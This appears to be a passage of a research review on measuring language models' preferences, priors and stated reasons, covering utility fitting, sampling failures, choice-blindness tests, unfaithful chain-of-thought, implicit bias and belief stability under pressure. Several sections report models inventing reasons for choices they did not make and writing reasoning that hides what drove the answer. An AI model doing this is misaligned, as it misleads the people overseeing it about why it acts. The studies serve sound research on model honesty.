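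$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma(y)^2}}\right).$$

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. For example, if *x* has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.8, and *y* has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.6, the fraction is 0.8/1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should choose *x* about 79% of the time. Fitting adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

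The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked the model about each pair ten times. To avoid asking about every pair, Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection, fitted the scale, and then asked mainly about options that had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

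The result is a scale of preference, not a set of probabilities over answers. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so a utility of 2 is not "twice as much" as a utility of 1. The scale also doesn't show what a model would produce by itself. Asking Qwen3-4B about all 435 pairs of numbers from 1 to 30 would show how often it picks 17 over 15, but not how often it answers 17 when it isn't offered any numbers.

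A good fit is not enough to show that the preferences are real. *How AI Systems Think About Education* quotes Mazeika and colleagues as finding that the scale accounts for choices more accurately as models get larger. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted scales predicted more than 85% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting. But left-out pairs usually share a format with the pairs used for fitting, so this check cannot detect a preference that the format created.

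Suppose a model always chooses the option that comes first, and the experimenter always lists options in alphabetical order. Its choices will perfectly fit a single utility scale that falls from A to Z, and the scale will predict the choice in every pair left out of the fit. If the experimenter instead shows each pair in both orders, the same rule will make every option win half the time, and the model will look indifferent.

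Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raised this kind of objection to surveys that compare a model's values with those of human cultures. They tested three assumptions: that the answers reflect a property of the model and not the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They concluded that survey methods have significant limitations and called for systematic robustness checks. They studied cultural surveys, so their results do not refute any particular utility scale. But fitted utilities also rest on the first assumption, and researchers can test it by changing the format, refitting the scale and comparing the two scales.

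Another test is whether the fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes giving a model the same task twice, framed as a competition entry. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high in one case, and an outcome it had ranked low in the other. Judges then compared the two pieces of work in both orders. If the utilities acted as incentives, the work for the favoured outcome should have been better, but the paper reports a gap between utilities and behaviour. This weakens the idea that the utilities measure something like wanting, though a model that always did its best would also show no difference, regardless of its preferences.

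### Asking for the whole distribution

A model can also write out its probabilities when asked. In their experiment with US states, Zhang and colleagues saw that such a list can be far more varied than the model's single answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this difference in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a distribution and asked it for one draw at a time, making 200 separate requests for each distribution. When the instructions gave A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the chances, it changed to B. When 1 and 5 were supposed to come up equally often and 2, 3 and 4 never, it always answered 1. The model was therefore using the instructions, but it gave the same answer on every draw from a given distribution.

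Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for draws, including pointing out the bias and having the model work through a sampling algorithm. Averaged over five target distributions, 43% to 52% of the probability would still have to move to match the target, depending on the method. The algorithm failed because it needs a random number, which the model had to supply. When asked directly for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of replies. With two ways of asking for the whole distribution in a single reply, only 3% of the probability would have to move.

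Raising the temperature could not have helped much. On some targets, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

The prompts stated each target, so the model could describe the target by repeating the prompt. A test with opinion surveys is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions, each with a five-point scale, from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. When they pooled the 100 answers to each question, 46% of the probability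 would have had to move to a different answer to match the real survey. When they instead asked the model how Americans would answer, the figure was 22%.

They also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three smaller models, asking both versions to sample from stated target distributions. The table shows the average share of probability that was misplaced.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
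|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In OLMo-2, for which every intermediate version is public, the error grew from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example replies, to 0.41 after preference training and to 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The stages came in a fixed order, so this doesn't show what any one of them would do alone. The word "cannot" in the paper's title is a little too strong, because the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B drew from the 70/30 target with an error of only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base version.

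If written distributions are to measure a model's prior, they should at least stay the same when the question is repeated. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* with nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The prompt described a traveller, named a departure airport and listed 300 US airports, and the model wrote a probability for each destination. The researchers asked each question up to 20 times.

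A pilot study compared this method with asking for one destination at a time. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 replies at temperature 0.2. At temperature 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of replies and Chicago's other large airport, Midway, in the rest. Its written distributions covered about 35 airports at either temperature. In the main experiment, the same model gave its most probable airport an average probability of 17%.

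The most probable airports in these lists were fairly stable. In 36 of 74 comparisons between repeated requests, the top five were exactly the same, and most of the variation was among the less likely destinations. O'Hare stayed in the top five no matter how Huang and colleagues shuffled the list of airports. But different models gave very different distributions. Across 20 kinds of traveller, pairs of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination only 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the pair.

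Huang and colleagues call these distributions "implicit world priors" and define them as a product of pretraining. Their experiments could not test whether the distributions come from pretraining, because all nine models had also been through instruction tuning. The researchers also had no data on where real travellers go, but the models disagree with each other, so most of them must be wrong to some degree.

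### When the readings disagree

Llama-3.3-70B's replies put all the probability on O'Hare, while its written distribution spread it over dozens of airports. Either could be called its prior, but the replies came from asking for one destination and the distribution from asking for probabilities. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain every day, but may say only "rain" or "dry", will be right most often if she always says "rain". Similarly, a model asked to name one destination may reasonably give its best guess each time. If it does, its replies and the token probabilities behind them show which airport it thinks is most likely, but not how likely it thinks that airport is.

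This defence does not cover GPT-4o's failure to draw from a 70/30 split, because the model was instructed to draw samples, not to give its best guess. It also doesn't apply to a free choice of number, where there is no fact for the model to estimate. Qwen3-4B's prior over numbers from 1 to 30 is the probability it gives to each reply. If it wrote down 1/30 for every number, it would be describing a fair draw rather than its own behaviour.

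The role of a prior in Bayes' rule suggests a test for questions about the world. A distribution counts as the model's prior if it predicts what the model will conclude from new evidence. On this view, an experimenter has to find out whether the model uses the distribution it writes down or the frequencies of its single answers, because neither is the prior by definition.

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now an old model. The tasks were medical predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, made with a linear formula that multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. To obtain the *stated prior*, they prompted the language model for an estimate of each weight and of that estimate's uncertainty. They did this with 100 wordings of the task and combined the answers.

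To find the prior that the model used in context, they asked it to make predictions as if it were a linear formula, for 25 made-up patients at a time. They gave it no solved examples, so the predictions could reflect only its prior expectations. They then calculated the weights that best reproduced each set of predictions. Repeating this many times gave a distribution of weights to compare with the stated one.

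The two distributions differed on all five medical tasks. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference), the difference ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The weights the model used were often close to zero, as if it had little information about which measurements mattered, while the stated prior was more informative. Capstick and colleagues suggested that the stated prior might misrepresent the information in the model, or that the model might be unable to use that information when making predictions. They thought the second explanation more likely because the weights in use were so close to zero.

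The priors a model states can be good ones for someone else to adopt, even if they don't guide the model's own predictions. Capstick and colleagues gave a model's stated priors to an ordinary statistical program, which then learned from real patients. In their study of people living with dementia, the program reached its best accuracy at predicting urinary tract infections about 220 days earlier than it would have with an uninformative prior. The information in the stated priors was therefore in the model, even though the model made little use of it in its own predictions.

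Other results suggest that the two readings have a common source. Jang and colleagues varied the survey questions' wording and option order between calls, then pooled the answers. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the gap between the answers and the model's own written distribution from 0.51 to 0.29. Any added variety would have moved such concentrated answers closer to most other distributions, but the pooled answers ended up closer to the written distribution than to an even spread. Some of what the model could express in other ways was missing from its answers to a single fixed prompt.

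There may also be cases where no distribution passes the test. Capstick and colleagues gave 25 solved examples to GPT-3.5-turbo and compared its new predictions with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the prior they had extracted. They could make this comparison only where the model still behaved like a linear formula. The two sets of predictions agreed well on diabetes but not on heart disease, where the prior extracted from the model's own predictions failed to predict what the model would learn from evidence.

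## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its choices

A model can also give a *stated reason* for its choice, such as "this drug is safer". To test whether that reason explains the choice, researchers give the model many similar choices and find the feature of the options that best predicts its picks, called the *revealed driver*. If the model names a different feature, its stated reason probably doesn't explain the choice, even if it sounds sensible. Psychologists made this comparison with people long before it was possible with language models.

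### The reasons people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wenbin Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They cited differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them using general theories about why someone would make them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that such explanations can still be accurate if the theory happens to be right.

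People will even defend choices they did not make. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for their reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

People's stated reasons can also fail to match their choices in more practical matters. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting help, although it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but they ranked it lower. A model whose stated reasons didn't match its choices would therefore not differ from people in that respect.

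### Two drugs and four attributes

Freedman and Toni compared models' choices with the attribute each model named as most important. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without a reasoning mode. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. Each drug had a low, medium or high level of efficacy, adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment), safety and durability. Freedman and Toni asked the models to choose the drug that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years.

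For each theme, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit a statistical model and another 100 to test it. They showed each problem in four layouts, varying the order of the attributes and the order of the options, and asked about each layout three times.

To fit the choices, they coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute *f*, let *d_f* be option A's level minus option B's, which can range from −2 to 2. If *p* is the probability of choosing A, then

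$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\, d_f.$$

The constant β₀ allows for a tendency to pick whichever option is labelled A. Each β_f measures how much the language model's choices depend on attribute *f*, and the product β_f d_f is that attribute's contribution to the decision. The revealed driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the formula predicts.

The coefficients in this example are made up, and β₀ is zero.

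| Attribute | Coefficient | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | medium | high | −1 | −1.2 |
| Safety | 0.9 | high | low | +2 | +1.8 |
| Durability | 0.5 | low | medium | −1 | −0.5 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | high | medium | +1 | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to 0.5, so *p* is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62, and the formula predicts drug A. Safety contributes most to this prediction, even though efficacy has the largest coefficient, because the drugs differ by two levels in safety and only one in efficacy. If the language model picked drug A and named efficacy as its reason, it would be citing an attribute on which drug A is worse.

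The formula succeeded on 80.4% of the test problems, compared with 69.2% for a simpler rule that weighted every attribute equally, so the fitted coefficients captured real differences in how much the attributes mattered. The attributes the language models named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. Asking the models in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was did no better, at 61.3%.

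The models were not naming attributes at random. In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these irrelevant attributes in at most 0.3% of replies, and the formula identified them as the driver in at most 1.6% of cases.

### How much the 61% shows

The 61% figure makes the models' reports look worse than they are. The driver always favours the option that the formula predicts, but in about a fifth of cases the language model chose the other option. Naming a real advantage of the option it chose would then count as a mismatch. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the models named the driver in about 76% of those choices.

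However, chance agreement is also high, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the three levels are equally common, a model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would name the one that drove the choice roughly 60% of the time. The models' reports therefore seem to contain some information about what drove each choice, but not much.

Many of the mismatches were close calls. Freedman and Toni also identified the attribute that contributed most to the option the model had actually chosen, and ranked the decisions by how far its contribution exceeded the next largest. The models named a different attribute in 42% of decisions in the quarter with the smallest margins, and in 11% of those in the quarter with the largest.

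The strongest evidence that these mismatches matter comes from removing attributes from the descriptions. In 314 cases where the stated reason and the revealed driver differed, removing the revealed driver from both descriptions changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36% of the time. The revealed driver usually had more influence, but the named attribute often had some.

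The revealed driver is only a reconstruction from the model's choices. A model might first reject any drug with low safety and then compare the other attributes, and a formula that adds up contributions could predict most of its choices without describing that process. Two alternative formulas picked the same driver as the original in 92% to 96% of cases, so the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. But all three were fitted to choices alone, in artificial problems with a few neatly graded attributes.

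*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for how models weigh errors. Researchers ask a model how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and estimate the same ratio from its decisions. The paper also found the self-reports imperfect.

### Reasons for choices the model did not make

Wu adapted the choice-blindness experiment to the work of people who rate AI replies for training. Fifty people chose the better of two replies, then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected reply in place of the one they had chosen. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One person, who had compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet.

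Wu then tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of replies. After a model had chosen one reply and explained why, the experimenter calmly remarked that it had preferred the other and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false remark in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one reply as unhelpful and repetitive, but when told it had preferred that reply, it praised it for directly addressing the user's request.

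The comparison with people is uneven because the models' original choices and explanations were still in their context. Wu therefore repeated the test with only the letter of the first choice in the context. Acceptance of the false remarks rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models still detected nearly every false remark. The surge from near zero to over 50% in the paper's abstract describes DeepSeek-R1, not the models in general.

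Wu concludes that models detect a false remark by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. Yet a model's internal state in a conversation depends entirely on the text so far, so any model that answers correctly has to use that text. The more worrying result is that some models wrote reasons for a choice that the text contradicted. They did this more often when their original preference was weak. (Most models also gave in when the experimenter pressed them openly, but that concerns yielding to pressure rather than knowing one's reasons.)

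### Explanations of a random draw

A model can correctly report its choice and still invent the reason for it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's internal state, including any secret choice, was the same too. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

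When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They were therefore able to keep a secret choice, and this result must have another cause.

Shkolnikov also used the sampling program to draw an answer and added it to the conversation. The models' reports then matched the drawn answer in about 99% of cases, and their explanations gave a reason for whichever option had been drawn. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models gave that reason when asked.

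The same point applies to Qwen3-8B's nearly even split between 15 and 17. If the program draws 15, nothing in the model before the draw distinguishes that run from one that produces 17. The statement "I chose 15 because it seemed more random than 17" therefore can't explain the difference between the two runs. Shkolnikov's experiment rules out a reason for this particular draw, but a more general explanation of the probabilities could still be right, for example that the model tends to avoid round numbers.

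### Principles and choices

A model may also endorse a general principle and then choose against it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then gave them specific cases. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the cases for that question, the model had to fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer.

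One study measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed it. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in only 60% of cases would score 0.4. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, neither of which is a current model.

Some of these apparent inconsistencies may not be real. The model was asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then had to choose a partner as "Peter", whose tastes might differ from most people's. It was also asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of the specific cases a car would hit two people to spare five. Someone could accept sacrificing one person but not two without contradiction. The pronoun test allows only "she" or "he", so no single answer can be neutral.

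Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, avoided some of these problems by comparing the justification and the action within the same reply. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and had other models sort the replies by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The sorting models placed 86% of the replies in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people.

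Justifications and actions mostly corresponded, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage justifications for actions that fitted lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral decoupling* and treat it as a logical failure.

That conclusion depends on whether an action can be assigned a stage. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons behind a decision. Two people may both refuse to steal a medicine, one from fear of prison and the other from respect for the law, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal either person's stage. Part of the decoupling could therefore come from how the judges scored the actions.

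### Bias that models disavow

Social bias is a more serious case, because models explicitly reject stereotypes that still affect their output. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe earlier research in which models spoke positively of African Americans when asked directly. But when the models read the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, they were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and to convict them of crimes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models to state the unbiased answer but leaves the biased association in place.

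*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) examined whether reasoning before answering changes a model's implicit social bias. In its test, a model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and writes a man's or a woman's name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", beside each. The score is the share of career words paired with the man's name, plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1. If six of seven career words go to Ben and five of seven family words go to Julia, the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57. Even pairing gives 0, and fully stereotyped pairing gives 1.

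The researchers tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times per model and condition. The table shows the average scores.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reduction is clearest in Claude, because the only change was turning reasoning on. The GPT row compares two different models, so differences in their training could explain some of the reduction. Llama had no reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step.

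They then repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. For example, people often write "cause damage" and "restore peace", and the models tended to pair "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these pairings in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that post-training emphasised, so it counteracts only the associations that a model has learned to treat as wrong. They did not examine the reasoning texts, so this remains a conjecture.

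A high score on this test does not necessarily mean that a model endorses a stereotype. The instructions give no basis for pairing "Julia" with one word rather than another, so a model may simply pair words that usually go together. This explanation does not fit the dialect results, where the models were judging people's employment and guilt. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say that many biases grow with each generation of models, but the results for Claude and GPT suggest that this trend may depend on whether models are tested with reasoning turned on.

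### Whether written reasoning shows what moved the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, as it did in Claude's word pairings, while an explanation added afterwards cannot. But even reasoning written beforehand may leave out what most influenced the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports signs that 15 frontier models favoured certain answers because of the form of the question, then wrote reasoning to support those answers. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" when comparing two rivers might answer "yes" both when asked whether the first is longer and when asked whether the second is. Its reasoning would discuss the rivers' lengths each time without mentioning this lean. Mistakes in recalling facts could produce similar contradictions. The paper gives several kinds of evidence against that explanation,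 but it does not trace the process inside the models.

Researchers sometimes test for such rationalisation by removing the reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. If it does, the model may have written the reasoning to fit a conclusion it had already reached. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that this test can mislead. Answers stayed the same mostly where the model already had a strong belief, while reasoning that misrepresented the basis of an answer was more common where the belief was weak. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 would give the same answer with or without working, but any working they showed could still be honest.

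In Freedman and Toni's more recent comparison, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B named the revealed driver more often in all three themes when reasoning was on. The largest increase was for GPT-5-nano on public policies, from 55% to 75%. Ministral-3-14B named it less often in all three, falling from 66% to 46% on policies, although its reasoning version was a separately trained model. Reasoning seems to make some models' stated reasons more accurate, but each new model needs to be tested for this.

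Several of these studies, using different methods, suggest that weak preferences are a common source of unreliable reasons. Models more often accepted a choice they had not made when their preference was weak, and more often named the wrong attribute when a decision was close. Many of the defaults that matter in practice involve weak preferences, because the context gives the model little basis for choosing.

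### Models that describe their dispositions correctly

Some models can report tendencies that nobody has described to them. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The examples did not name the tendency, but the models later described themselves with significant accuracy as risk-seeking or risk-averse.

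Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detailed reports. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos that differed in five attributes. For each character, they drew a weight for each attribute at random between −100 and 100. The character always preferred the option with the higher weighted total, so Macbeth might prefer small condos with low ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

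The models' later choices followed the weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. The original models, without this training, gave answers that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense about what people want in a condo could not explain the result.

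Training also improved the reports. After seeing the correct weights for half of the characters, the models reported weights for the other half that correlated with the actual weights at 0.74 and 0.75. They also became better at reporting preferences the researchers had not taught them.

This is good evidence that models have some knowledge of their dispositions, but it doesn't show how they get it. Training on Macbeth's choices might teach a model both to choose like Macbeth and to describe him correctly, in which case it would not need to examine its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

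The result is compatible with Freedman and Toni's, because Plunkett and colleagues compared general weights across many choices, while Freedman and Toni asked which attribute mattered most in one decision. A model could correctly report that it usually gives the most weight to efficacy and still fail to report that safety decided between two particular drugs.

An accurate report also does not necessarily justify a choice. Macbeth's taste for low ceilings was chosen at random, so a model that reports it correctly explains its choice without giving any reason to prefer low ceilings. Training models to report their reasons more accurately could reduce the number of invented reasons, but it would not supply a missing justification.

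## Whether defaults survive rewording, pressure and evidence

A model may cling to a default that it has no good reason for, or abandon one that it could easily defend. To compare such cases we need a measure of how firm a default is. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives one:

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}.$$

The left side is the *posterior log-odds* of A against B, which equals the prior log-odds plus the *weight of the evidence*. The weights of independent pieces of evidence add up.

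Suppose a model gives A a prior probability of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. It then receives several independent items of evidence, each three times as probable if B is true as if A is true.

| Items of evidence | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

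The fifth piece of evidence overturns the prior. Each piece lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability hardly changes at first and then falls quickly. After two pieces, the model would seem almost unaffected, although it is nearly halfway to changing its answer. It would take nine such pieces to overturn a prior of 0.9999, but only one to overturn a prior of 0.6.

Anything equally probable under A and B has zero weight as evidence, so repeating it should not change the default. A well-behaved default therefore changes only in response to evidence, and only as much as the evidence warrants.

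### How examples shift the odds

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 50 wordings of a sentence about a coin that had just landed. Every model favoured heads. Telling a base model how often the coin came up heads made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of about 0.6 to 0.8. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated frequency somewhat better, mostly for coins that always or never landed heads.

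Flips in the prompt had more effect than a statement about the coin. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, but after 100 flips they still did not match it. Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 50 flips from a coin that favoured heads, followed by 50 from one that favoured tails. The models adjusted to the change faster than a learner who counted every flip equally. Their predictions fitted a rule that shrinks the old counts of heads and tails slightly before adding each new flip.

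If the counts shrink by 10% with each new flip, they eventually level off at a total of about ten, however many flips the model is given. The initial preference for heads then fades quickly, but so does the effect of every later flip, so no run of flips can make the model very confident in any estimate. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless concluded that most errors came from poor priors, not faulty updating.

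The same equation describes defaults that matter more than those about coin flips. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used sets of 1,000 questions that asked a model whether it would make a given statement. The prompt began with as many as 128 such questions, answered the way a persona like a psychopath or a moral nihilist would answer them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not normally answer this way. As the number of examples grew, its probability of matching the persona rose slowly, then sharply, and then levelled off, like the probability of B in the table above.

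They could also move this default without examples, through *steering*. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activations between two contrasting sets of inputs, then added a multiple of it while the model answered. In their account, steering changes the prior log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt, while the weight of *N* examples grows as *N* raised to a power below 1, so later examples count for less. If the weight grew with the square root of *N*, it would take 18 items instead of five to overcome the prior of 0.99. The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit.

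A hundred answers in the voice of a psychopath are good evidence about what sort of answer comes next in the text, but not that those answers are right. This means Bigelow and colleagues measured how firmly a model holds its expectations about the conversation. Those expectations could change completely without changing what the model would say about the world in other contexts.

### Rewording a moral dilemma

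A change of wording may be enough to reverse a default that is close to even odds. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) looked for such reversals in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, none of them current, judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers then varied the story or the way they asked for a verdict.

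| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| An irrelevant detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark that blames or supports the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The place of the instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
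| The request for a verdict, removed altogether | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of irrelevant details as noise, because these details changed 7.5% of verdicts, while the models disagreed with themselves across repeated runs on 8.3% of dilemmas. This comparison makes the models look slightly more stable than they are, because the 8.3% counts a dilemma if any one of three runs differed, whereas the 7.5% comes from comparing single verdicts with the usual one. For GPT-4.1, irrelevant details changed 7.3% of verdicts and the noise was only 3.9%, so the details probably had a small real effect.

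Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, but some of that effect may be reasonable. A first-person account comes from someone with an interest in the verdict, and a careful judge would allow for that. The retold stories also dropped the forum's special vocabulary and came with evaluation prompts adapted to the new format. Since moving the instructions alone could change a fifth of verdicts, the new prompts may explain part of the 24.3%.

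The last three rows come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts changed the least, so the table exaggerates how much more the form of the question matters than the story. The 55% also includes errors from sorting free-form advice into categories, a task on which two people agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9% when nobody asked for a verdict. It is hard to say which of these two figures describes the models' default moral judgment.

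Stability across repeated samples partly predicted stability across rewordings. When a model nearly always gave the same verdict on a dilemma, a rewording had an estimated 15% to 25% chance of changing it. When its verdicts varied a lot between runs, the chance was 35% to 55%. We would expect this from the log-odds measure, because dividing the odds by 3 lowers a probability of 0.6 to 0.33 but lowers 0.99 only to 0.97.

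The models blamed narrators slightly more often when the narrators defended themselves. In one story, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault, but three blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with a claim that he had done nothing wrong. Across all the stories, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a remark that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions are at least weak evidence, so some of these changes may be sensible updates. Models that reason before answering were not much steadier, and changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form of the question changed.

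### Pressure without evidence

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* tested five statements that are far less open to dispute than the answers to many moral dilemmas, and that a model should give up last: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The idea comes partly from accounts of *hinge commitments*, the untested certainties that Wittgenstein compared to hinges. The researchers reasoned that if a model held the five statements in anything like this way, it should keep them even when it could not answer an argument against them.

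They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The user then applied up to 20 turns of pressure of four kinds:

- sceptical arguments that a model trained on text cannot really know anything;
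- appeals to friendship and trust;
- demands that the model extend its earlier concessions to the statement in question;
- criticism of the way the model was arguing.

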